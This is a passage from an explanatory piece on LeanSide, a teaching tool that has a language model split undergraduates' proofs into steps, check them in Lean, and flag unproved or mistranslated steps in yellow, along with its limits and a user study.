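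The same Berkeley group built *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) around this comparison, for undergraduates who know no Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photograph. A language model splits the proof into small units and labels each as a declaration, such as "let M be the largest entry", or an assertion. In the design on the workshop slides, each assertion becomes a separate Lean lemma. Declarations are always green. An assertion is green if the system proves it and yellow, with an error message, if it does not. Clicking on a step shows an explanation of its Lean version in ordinary language, so the student can check whether it matches what they meant.

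Guo and colleagues treat silent repair as a failure because it leaves students unable to tell whether their original argument was right. Under that rule, the wrong factorisation of the cubic should stay in the proof as its own assertion and turn yellow. The system also highlights ambiguous phrases and shows how it interpreted them.

A yellow mark can also mean that the prover was too weak or the translation was wrong. Language models translate in both directions, and in the HERMES audit, experts judged only 80% to 86% of translated steps faithful. A student can catch a bad translation by reading the interpretation beside each step, but only if they know the mathematics well enough to notice the difference. Guo and colleagues studied 23 participants alongside a classroom deployment to find out which features helped students improve their proofs and which left them stuck.
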